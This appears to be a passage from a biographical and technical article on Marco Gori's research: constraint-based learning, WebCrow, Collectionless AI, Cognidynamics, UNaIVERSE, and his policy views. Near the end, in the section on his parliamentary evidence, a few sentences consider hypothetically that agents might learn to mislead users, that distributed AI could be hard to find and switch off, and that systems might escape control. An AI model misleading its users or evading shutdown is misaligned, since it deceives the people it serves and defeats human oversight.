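In September 2011, Gori gave an invited talk called "Learning from constraints" at a European machine learning conference in Athens. By then the subject was his main line of research. Michelangelo Diligenti and Stefano Melacci, both at Siena, were among his closest collaborators on it.

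The usual way to train a neural network is to show it labelled examples. But people often know general facts as well, such as that every penguin is a bird. In Gori's framework, labelled examples and such rules are both constraints, conditions that the learned functions should satisfy. Training looks for the functions that minimise

total cost = E + λ · R + μ · S.

E is the penalty for errors on the labelled examples, and R is the penalty for breaking the rules. S measures how complicated the functions are, which steers training towards smooth functions and away from those that change abruptly between similar inputs. The numbers λ and μ set how much the rules and the smoothness count. In the FBK CV, Gori compares the mathematics to that of support vector machines, an older learning method that also balances errors against smoothness.

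To include a logical rule in this sum, one has to turn it into a number. Suppose a network looks at a picture and gives a score p for "penguin" and a score b for "bird", each between 0 (false) and 1 (true). "Every penguin is a bird" then means that b should be at least as high as p. One way to measure a violation is

penalty = max(0, p − b).

If p = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the network gives a high score to "penguin" but a low one to "bird", and the penalty is 0.5. If b rises to 0.9, the penalty is zero. It is also zero for a sparrow with p = 0 and b = 1, because the rule does not require every bird to be a penguin.

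The formula comes from a version of logic in which statements can be partly true. In this logic, "if A, then B" has the truth value 1 − A + B, capped at 1, and the penalty is 1 minus that value. In the example, the truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

A labelled example can be written in the same form, as a rule about a single picture, whereas "every penguin is a bird" applies to all pictures. The label "penguin" means "if true, then penguin". The first score is then 1, so the penalty is max(0, 1 − p), which is 0.1 when p = 0.9. The label "not a penguin" means "if penguin, then false", with penalty p.

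The network can therefore learn about one concept from a label for another. If a picture is labelled "penguin" but not "bird", the penalty for the label falls as p approaches 1, and the penalty for the rule falls as b rises towards p. Both penalties are zero only when p = b = 1, so the network learns to call the picture a bird although nobody labelled it as one. The rule also applies to unlabelled pictures, which are usually much easier to collect.

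On an unlabelled picture, however, the penalty does not show which score is wrong. The network can satisfy the rule by raising b or by lowering p. Suppose everything else it has learned favours p = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and moving away from these values costs the square of the distance. The best compromise then minimises

(p − 0.9)² + (b − 0.4)² + λ · max(0, p − b).

With λ = 0.2, p = 0.8 and b = 0.5, so the network still breaks the rule. From λ = 0.5 upwards, both scores are 0.65. The rule now holds, but the penguin score has fallen. If the picture does show a penguin, the rule has made the bird score more accurate and the penguin score less accurate. A network could satisfy the rule on every picture by never recognising a penguin, so it still needs labelled examples.

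The choice of λ therefore matters, and logic alone does not determine it. With several rules, each may need its own weight. A rule with exceptions, such as "birds fly", should have a lower weight than one that always holds. If its weight is too high, training will push the model to predict that penguins fly.

The choice of logic also affects training. Another common translation of the penguin rule gives the penalty p · (1 − b), which treats the scores like independent probabilities. For p = 0.9 and b = 0.4, it gives 0.54, close to the earlier value. But if the network is undecided and gives 0.5 to both, the earlier penalty is zero and this one is 0.25. Both penalties agree with ordinary logic when every score is 0 or 1, but they push the network in different directions while it is uncertain, as it is during most of the training.

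Checking a rule can also take a lot of computation. The penguin rule needs one calculation per picture. For 10,000 papers, a rule about pairs, such as "if one paper cites another, they have the same topic", can need about 100 million calculations, and a rule about groups of three can need about a trillion. In practice, a program has to check a sample or apply the rule only to pairs already known to be linked. Some translations also add local minima, the problem Gori had studied in Florence.

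Gori brought the approach together in a textbook, *Machine Learning: A Constraint-Based Approach*, which ICAR-CNR lists as a 560-page book from 2018. On Gori's SAILab page, Yoshua Bengio, his former co-author from Montreal, recommends it for covering "the perceptual as well as the symbolic, soft as well as hard constraints". A hard constraint must hold exactly, while a soft one, like the penguin rule above, can be broken with a penalty. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine also endorse the book there. These endorsements are promotional, but Baldi also mentions the book's problems and worked solutions, which make it usable for teaching.

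Combining neural networks with logic is now its own field, called neuro-symbolic AI. Gori still works in it, and the University of Siena lists a 2026 paper on benchmarks for the field among his latest publications.

### The chair at Côte d'Azur

From 2019 to 2023, Gori held a research chair in "Learning and reasoning with constraints" at 3IA Côte d'Azur, an interdisciplinary AI institute at Université Côte d'Azur in southern France. According to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Chairholder*, the aim was to describe learning, inference and reasoning within one mathematical framework, in which constraints represent both general knowledge and labelled examples.

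The same profile lists Gori as a member of Maasai, a team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Maasai stands for "Models and Algorithms for Artificial Intelligence", according to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Pierre-Alexandre Mattei*.

Gori no longer holds the chair. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Former 3IA Axis 1 Chairs* lists him with the dates 2019–2023, and its *Chairs* page, which includes appointments made in 2026, does not list him among the current holders. His SAILab page still describes him as a chair holder in Nice, but that is out of date. He may still have a link with Maasai, since the profile naming him as a member is undated.

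The chair's results included a French version of WebCrow and a doctoral project by Kevin Mottin on explaining the decisions of neural networks. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *PhD students* lists the project under the title "Learning to Explain - Explain to Learn".

### WebCrow in French and crosswords for schools

*The WebCrow French Crossword Solver* (Angelini, Ernandes and colleagues, 2023) presented the first program for French crosswords. Two of the eight authors, Caroline Stehlé and Fanny Simões, worked at 3IA Côte d'Azur. Angelini and Ernandes by then worked at expert.ai, an Italian language technology company that supported the project. The company had also shown WebCrow in a contest against people at the IEEE's 2022 world congress on computational intelligence (*Webcrow*, 2022).

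French crosswords are harder than American ones to solve using past puzzles. The group had about 300,000 pairs of clues and answers, gathered with the help of the crossword writers Serge Prasil and Michel Labeaume, whereas a leading program for American crosswords used 6.4 million. French answers also include rare verb forms, and many clues involve playing with letters. The answer to "À la sortie de Strasbourg" ("at the exit of Strasbourg") is RG, the last two letters of the city's name. The answer to "À l'envers: coût" ("backwards: cost") is FIRAT, which is "tarif" reversed.

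Because the right word was often missing from the lists, the new version, WebCrow 2.0, filled the grid letter by letter. For each square, it added up the probabilities of all across candidates with a given letter there, did the same for the down candidates, and multiplied the two totals. Several wrong candidates that shared a correct letter could therefore still help identify it. The program fixed a letter if that letter was the most probable in both directions and the combined confidence exceeded 99.99%. A confidence of 99% was enough if each direction separately gave the letter more than 90%. The program then filled the remaining squares with whole words. Angelini and colleagues report that it was faster and more accurate than the people it faced in two challenges.

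More recently, Gori's group has used large language models to write crosswords. *From Arabic Text to Puzzles* (Zeinalipour, Saad and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that turns an Arabic text into an educational crossword, along with a dataset of over 50,000 entries. *Italian crossword generator* (Zeinalipour, Iaquinta and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work for Italian with several versions of GPT-3 and the older model BERT.

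In 2026, the group moved from crossword clues to quiz hints. For *MultiHint-9K*, Kamyar Zeinalipour and colleagues had one language model write hints and another check them and repair them if necessary. For the question "Who is the wife of the Hindu god Shiva?", the first hint repeated that she was Shiva's wife. The checking model rejected it, and the revised hint described her as the daughter of the mountain-king Himavan and queen Mena.

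The result was 9,987 questions with hints in English, Italian and Farsi. The group estimated that a third of the hints would have contained errors without the checking step. People had rated only about 3% of the output, to choose the models and set the standard. The group has not yet tested whether the hints help students learn.

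## Learning without stored data and public positions on AI, 2023–2026

The language models that Gori's group used for its crosswords and quizzes had learned from huge stored collections of text. Since 2023, Gori has argued for research into machines that learn without such collections, an approach he and Stefano Melacci call Collectionless AI. In *Collectionless Artificial Intelligence*, Gori and Melacci (2023) ask whether machines could gain intelligent skills as animals do, without keeping a record of everything they perceive.

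### The three rules

In their proposal, a learning program, or agent, has to follow three rules:

1. It can read a data collection only in sequence, one piece after another, and can't store it for later training.
2. It can't store what its sensors pick up for later use.
3. It can't store sequences of its own internal states, which would let it save the same data in processed form.

The agent may keep a small buffer of recent data, but the buffer's size must be O(1), so it doesn't grow however long the agent runs. If a camera takes 25 pictures a second, a buffer of 50 holds only the last two seconds of the 90,000 pictures taken in an hour. In the strictest version, the buffer holds a single sample.

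The agent may keep what it has learned, either as the weights of a neural network or as symbolic knowledge such as facts and logical rules. A running average is a simple case. If the average of the first t numbers is m, the next number z changes it to

m + (z − m) / (t + 1).

The program needs only m and t, and can discard each number after using it. The exact median, the middle value of a list, is harder to compute this way because a number that looks unimportant now may turn out to be the middle one later. A collectionless agent has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it must choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

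Learning from a stream of data was already studied as continual or lifelong learning. Gori and Melacci acknowledged this but considered their proposal more general. In their view, much of the work with labelled examples neglects time and uses models with no internal state that depends on what they did before.

Gori and Melacci also wanted to change how researchers test such systems. An agent that never stops learning has no separate test phase, so people would judge its progress by watching it at different stages. One proposed task is to listen to music and then continue playing it alone. In a harder version, the agent hears a guitar and a piano together and has to play only one of them. In 2023, Gori and Melacci knew of no machine learning agent that could generalise in this way with a one-sample buffer, the strictest form of Collectionless AI.

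### The arguments for giving up stored data

The argument from nature supports the idea that learning without an archive is possible, but it doesn't show that machines can do it efficiently. Gori and Melacci accepted that animals start life with brains shaped by evolution, and they wanted agents to pass on useful structures over generations. Brains may not strictly follow the third rule either. In sleeping rats, brain cells repeat patterns of activity from waking experience, which looks a lot like replaying a stored sequence.

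The privacy argument is stronger, because if a phone processes pictures and speech on the spot and keeps neither, there are no recordings to leak or sell. Some risk remains, because a network's weights can retain details of its training data, and language models have sometimes reproduced passages of their training text word for word.

Gori and Melacci also argued that collecting data on a huge scale is so expensive that a few companies and countries end up in control. Gori had made a similar point about search engines in *Web Dragons*. Many small agents on people's own devices would spread that control more widely. But the large companies also have computing power, engineers and customers, advantages they would keep even if stored data mattered less.

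Gori and Melacci suggested that an agent could save computation by asking only for the examples it needs, and that agents could help each other with short messages. But they admitted that "a reliable comparison on energy consumption can hardly be carried out", because their approach would save energy in big data centres but use more on very many small devices. If a million devices each drew ten extra watts continuously for learning, they would need ten megawatts in total. Lower energy use was therefore unproven, but Gori and his colleagues still listed energy efficiency among their guiding principles in 2025.

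The success of models trained on huge datasets is the most obvious reason to doubt the approach. Gori and Melacci wrote that their challenge might at first look "quite ridiculous" next to those results. They considered access to data probably the most important ingredient in the success of machine learning, and called their direction highly risky in the short term.

They replied that a growing number of devices, all learning continuously, could soon process more information than any company could collect. That may be true of the total, but each device would see only a small part of it. The agents would have to combine what they had learned without exchanging the raw data, and the 2023 proposal does not explain in detail how.

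### Forgetting

A network that learns from a stream can also lose earlier skills, because new examples change the weights those skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Take a network with two inputs and the output

y = a · x₁ + b · x₂,

where the weights a and b both start at 0. Example A has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Example B has inputs (1, 0) and target 0. The weights a = 0 and b = 1 fit both.

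Training on A alone raises both weights to 0.5, which gives the right answer of 1. Training on B alone then lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 0.5. The network now gets B right but gives 0.5 for A. If the program keeps alternating between A and B, its answer for A after each round is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. A program with stored examples can return to A at any time, but a collectionless agent has to wait until A turns up again.

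Gori and Melacci's rules allow some repetition. An agent may read a book or watch a film several times, as people do, provided that it processes the material afresh each time. This helps with anything in a library, but it also weakens the ban on collections, because an agent that can reopen the same library at any moment has much the same access to the data as one with its own copy. Repetition doesn't help with events that happen only once, such as a conversation at home.

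Melacci is working on the memory problem in a project called TINSELL ("Time-driveN StatEful Lifelong Learning"). Its models are recurrent networks whose state is a compact memory of what they have observed, so they should not need the whole context again for each prediction. In the University of Siena's *Artificial Intelligence meets "Time"*, Melacci describes the challenges as very complex and mostly related to memory that builds up over time. He gives no test results there, so it is unclear how much such a network remembers after a long stream of data.

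### Cognidynamics

In *An Introduction to Cognidynamics* (Gori, 2024), based on a talk at a conference on lifelong learning that July, Gori treated an agent's whole life as a single sequence. Learning then means changing the weights over time to minimize the total cost over that life.

In simplified form, let x(t) be the agent's state, which includes both the activity of its units and its weights. Let v(t) be the speed at which the weights change, which is what the agent controls. The aim is to minimise

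∫ L(x(t), v(t), t) dt,

where L is the cost at each moment and the integral runs from the beginning of the agent's life, time 0, to the end, time T.

Control theory pairs each number in x with a second number, called a costate, which measures how much a small change in the first number now would affect future cost. Hamilton's equations, which come from physics, describe how x and the list of costates, p, change together.

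The value of x is known at the start of the agent's life, but p is known only at the end, when no cost remains and p is zero. An exact solution therefore has to work back from the end, much as backpropagation through time does, which requires a record of everything that happened. Gori instead gives both x and p a value at the start and runs them forward. The agent can then learn as it goes, but the result is only an approximation.

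Running p forward can easily go wrong. Suppose a unit's activity fades over time according to

x′ = −x + input,

where x′ is the rate of change of x. The equation for its costate is then

p′ = p − ∂L/∂x.

An error in the starting value of p now grows as eᵗ, so an error of 0.001 reaches about 22 after ten units of time. The same error would shrink backwards in time.

Gori's theory requires extra learned parameters that keep the calculation stable and expose the agent to its environment gradually. In his account, the agent receives energy from the environment and dissipates it as it learns. To avoid building up too much energy, it must limit what it attends to. Gori compares this with newborn babies, whose blurred vision takes nearly a year to reach adult sharpness and may protect them from too much information. Their vision could also be blurred simply because their eyes and brains are still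 developing.

The theory's practical attraction is that its calculation is local, so each connection needs only information available at that place and time. According to Gori, earlier methods with this property worked only if feedback stayed local, the restriction he and Bengio had used for speech in 1989.

### UNaIVERSE

The group also built a network through which such agents could connect. *UNaIVERSE* (Melacci, Di Maio and colleagues, 2025), a November report that Gori co-wrote, describes it as a web of people and artificial agents. The network is peer-to-peer, so every device can both send and respond to requests. On the ordinary web, a browser requests a page from a server, and the company that runs the server controls the exchange.

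Agents can contact each other directly or join a community called a World. Each World has its own rules, and an agent can belong to only one World at a time. A newcomer receives a role that determines what it can do. In a World for teaching, for example, agents in one role might set exercises and agents in another might answer them. A special agent runs the World and can decide who gets in and track what members have done.

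The agents exchange encrypted messages directly, except in network configurations that require a relay. This design reduces dependence on central companies but does not remove it. Users need an account on the UNaIVERSE website, and a central service regularly issues the tokens that prove an agent's identity. Other agents can check a token without contacting the service, but whoever controls the service could presumably refuse to issue new ones. The operators of a World may also hold a lot of information about its members, although the original data stay on the members' devices.

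Despite its origins, UNaIVERSE doesn't require agents to follow the three rules. Any Python function can become an agent, including a large language model trained on a stored collection. The first code example in the report connects an image model that isn't expected to learn over time. This makes the network easier to use, but it also means that UNaIVERSE's success would not by itself prove that collectionless learning works.

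Melacci and colleagues compared their platform, UNaIVERSE, with eight others, including LangChain and CrewAI, and found that only theirs had all seven of the features they had chosen to compare. They did not compare speed, accuracy or energy use. Parts of UNaIVERSE were also unfinished. For instance, the module meant to learn to plan an agent's behaviour still only followed the World's rules.

In early 2026, UNaIVERSE became a start-up and spin-off of the University of Siena. The university names Gori as the company's co-founder and scientific director and presents it as an alternative to large AI models, with their central databases and "colossal" energy use. Gori therefore has a commercial interest in the case against centralised AI. He had been making that case for years before the company existed, so the interest doesn't explain where his views came from, but it is a reason to look for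 independent evidence, especially on energy use.

### Evidence to the Chamber of Deputies

Gori took the argument to the Italian parliament shortly after publishing it. He was due to speak on 19 September 2023 to the Chamber of Deputies' committee on industry, commerce and tourism, which was studying AI's implications for the Italian economy. He also submitted written evidence, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Gori, 2023).

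Earlier that year, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It divided the three researchers who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio stressed the risks of AI, while Yann LeCun expected it to bring a new "Risorgimento", or revival. Gori, who had recently discussed the letter with LeCun and Bengio, wrote that he fully shared LeCun's position and was equally convinced of the serious global risks that Hinton and Bengio had described.

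Gori's main concern was that a few private companies, mostly American and Chinese, held the large data collections. He thought this danger was hard to see because the companies' services were excellent and often free. Schools and businesses that came to rely on ChatGPT, for example, would be in trouble if a foreign government restricted access. He concluded that Italy, or at least Europe, needed its own technology, and he recommended supporting Collectionless AI.

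Gori doubted that governments could slow AI down through regulation. He wanted them to limit the build-up of large data collections instead, with an exception for science, especially biology and medicine. He was most critical of the constant collection of pictures, sound and similar data from social networks. He wrote that reducing data collections had something in common with reducing the production of nuclear weapons, though he acknowledged that comparing AI with nuclear technology seemed far-fetched at first.

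He also thought that Europe held back new initiatives by overemphasizing ethical and especially legal questions. He wanted it to focus on a few essentials, such as access to personal data and "privacy by design", which means building privacy into a product from the start. In Italy, he wanted companies and the public sector to stop hiring for bureaucratic work and generative AI to take over much of it. The savings could support small businesses and the care of children and elderly people. He expected AI to threaten many office jobs, especially low-level ones, and to widen the gap between rich and poor.

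Some of these positions are compatible. One can agree with LeCun that research should continue and with Hinton and Bengio that the risks are serious. One can also want fewer rules overall but a strict one on data.

The fit is worse when it comes to which risks matter. Hinton and Bengio worried especially that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. Spreading AI over millions of devices might weaken the large companies, but it would not ensure that the systems do what people want, and it could even make a dangerous system harder to find and switch off. Gori and Melacci suggested that constant interaction with people would make agents easier to control. That might help with everyday behaviour, but it is much less reassuring if an agent has learned to mislead its users.

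Gori's doubts about a slowdown also apply to his own proposal. Data is easy to copy and hide, so a limit on collections would be hard to enforce. If only Europe adopted one, its companies could fall further behind those in the United States and China. A worldwide limit would slow the development of large language models, which is close to the open letter's aim. Gori and Melacci hoped their approach would help slow the current concentration on such models.

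By September 2026, AI companies themselves were stepping up calls for a slowdown because they feared losing control, according to Euronews' *I colossi dell'IA intensificano gli appelli alla frenata* (2026). This makes political support for a slowdown more likely than in 2023, although governments would still need a way to enforce it.

The same month, after warnings from the United States that AI could escape human control, the television channel RaiNews24 interviewed Gori about the risks. The headline of Rainews' *I rischi dell'Intelligenza Artificiale, l'esperto* gives his view as "Basta non delegare le responsabilità umane" ("It is enough not to delegate human responsibilities"). This resembles his advice to parliament that professionals should use AI in their work but make the decisions themselves and answer for them. Taken literally, the headline does not address systems that escape control,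 since they would make decisions nobody delegated to them.

### Is AI running out of ideas?

Gori also suggested that the fundamental ideas behind the large companies' "spectacular results" were approaching saturation, in the undated abstract of *Collectionless AI and Nature-Inspired Learning*, a talk at Université Côte d'Azur, where he had held his research chair. He asked whether an "AI winter", a period when AI disappoints expectations and loses much of its funding, might be creeping into research. As a remedy, he again proposed moving intelligence from the cloud to people's own devices.

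In September 2026, Sanguinetti (2026) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale* the announcement that an OpenAI team had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The team used a system of agents based on an internal language model. Sanguinetti noted that the announcement had caused some controversy.

This doesn't directly refute Gori, who was talking about ideas and had said that applications were exploding. Language models, neural networks and systems of cooperating agents all existed well before 2026. A company can achieve new results by combining and improving such methods and using more computing power. The company may also have needed a new idea that it has not published, since the model is not open to the public.

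If the solution stands, it weakens Gori's conclusion, because researchers have less reason to abandon existing ideas that can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, even if no new ones are coming. The saturation claim is hard to test because people disagree about what counts as a fundamental idea. For example, training language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers greatly improved their reasoning, and one could call that a new idea or a combination of two old ones. Gori's better argument for Collectionless AI is that it might achieve things current methods don't, such as learning on a private device without keeping the user's data.

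### The Donald Hebb Award

Gori received the Donald Hebb Award at the 2026 world congress on computational intelligence, held in Maastricht from 21 to 26 June. The International Neural Network Society gives the award every year for exceptional, pioneering contributions to neural networks, particularly to computing methods inspired by the human brain. An international committee chooses the winner, according to the University of Siena.

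The award is named after Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who taught at McGill, which Gori visited as a student. Hebb proposed that a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to activate the other. This kind of learning is local, as in Cognidynamics, and needs no stored data.

The university names three earlier winners. Andrew Barto helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Christoph von der Malsburg developed models of how the brain's visual cortex organises itself. Sepp Hochreiter co-invented the LSTM, a recurrent network that can retain information for much longer than those Gori trained on speech in the 1980s. The university does not say which of Gori's works persuaded the committee.
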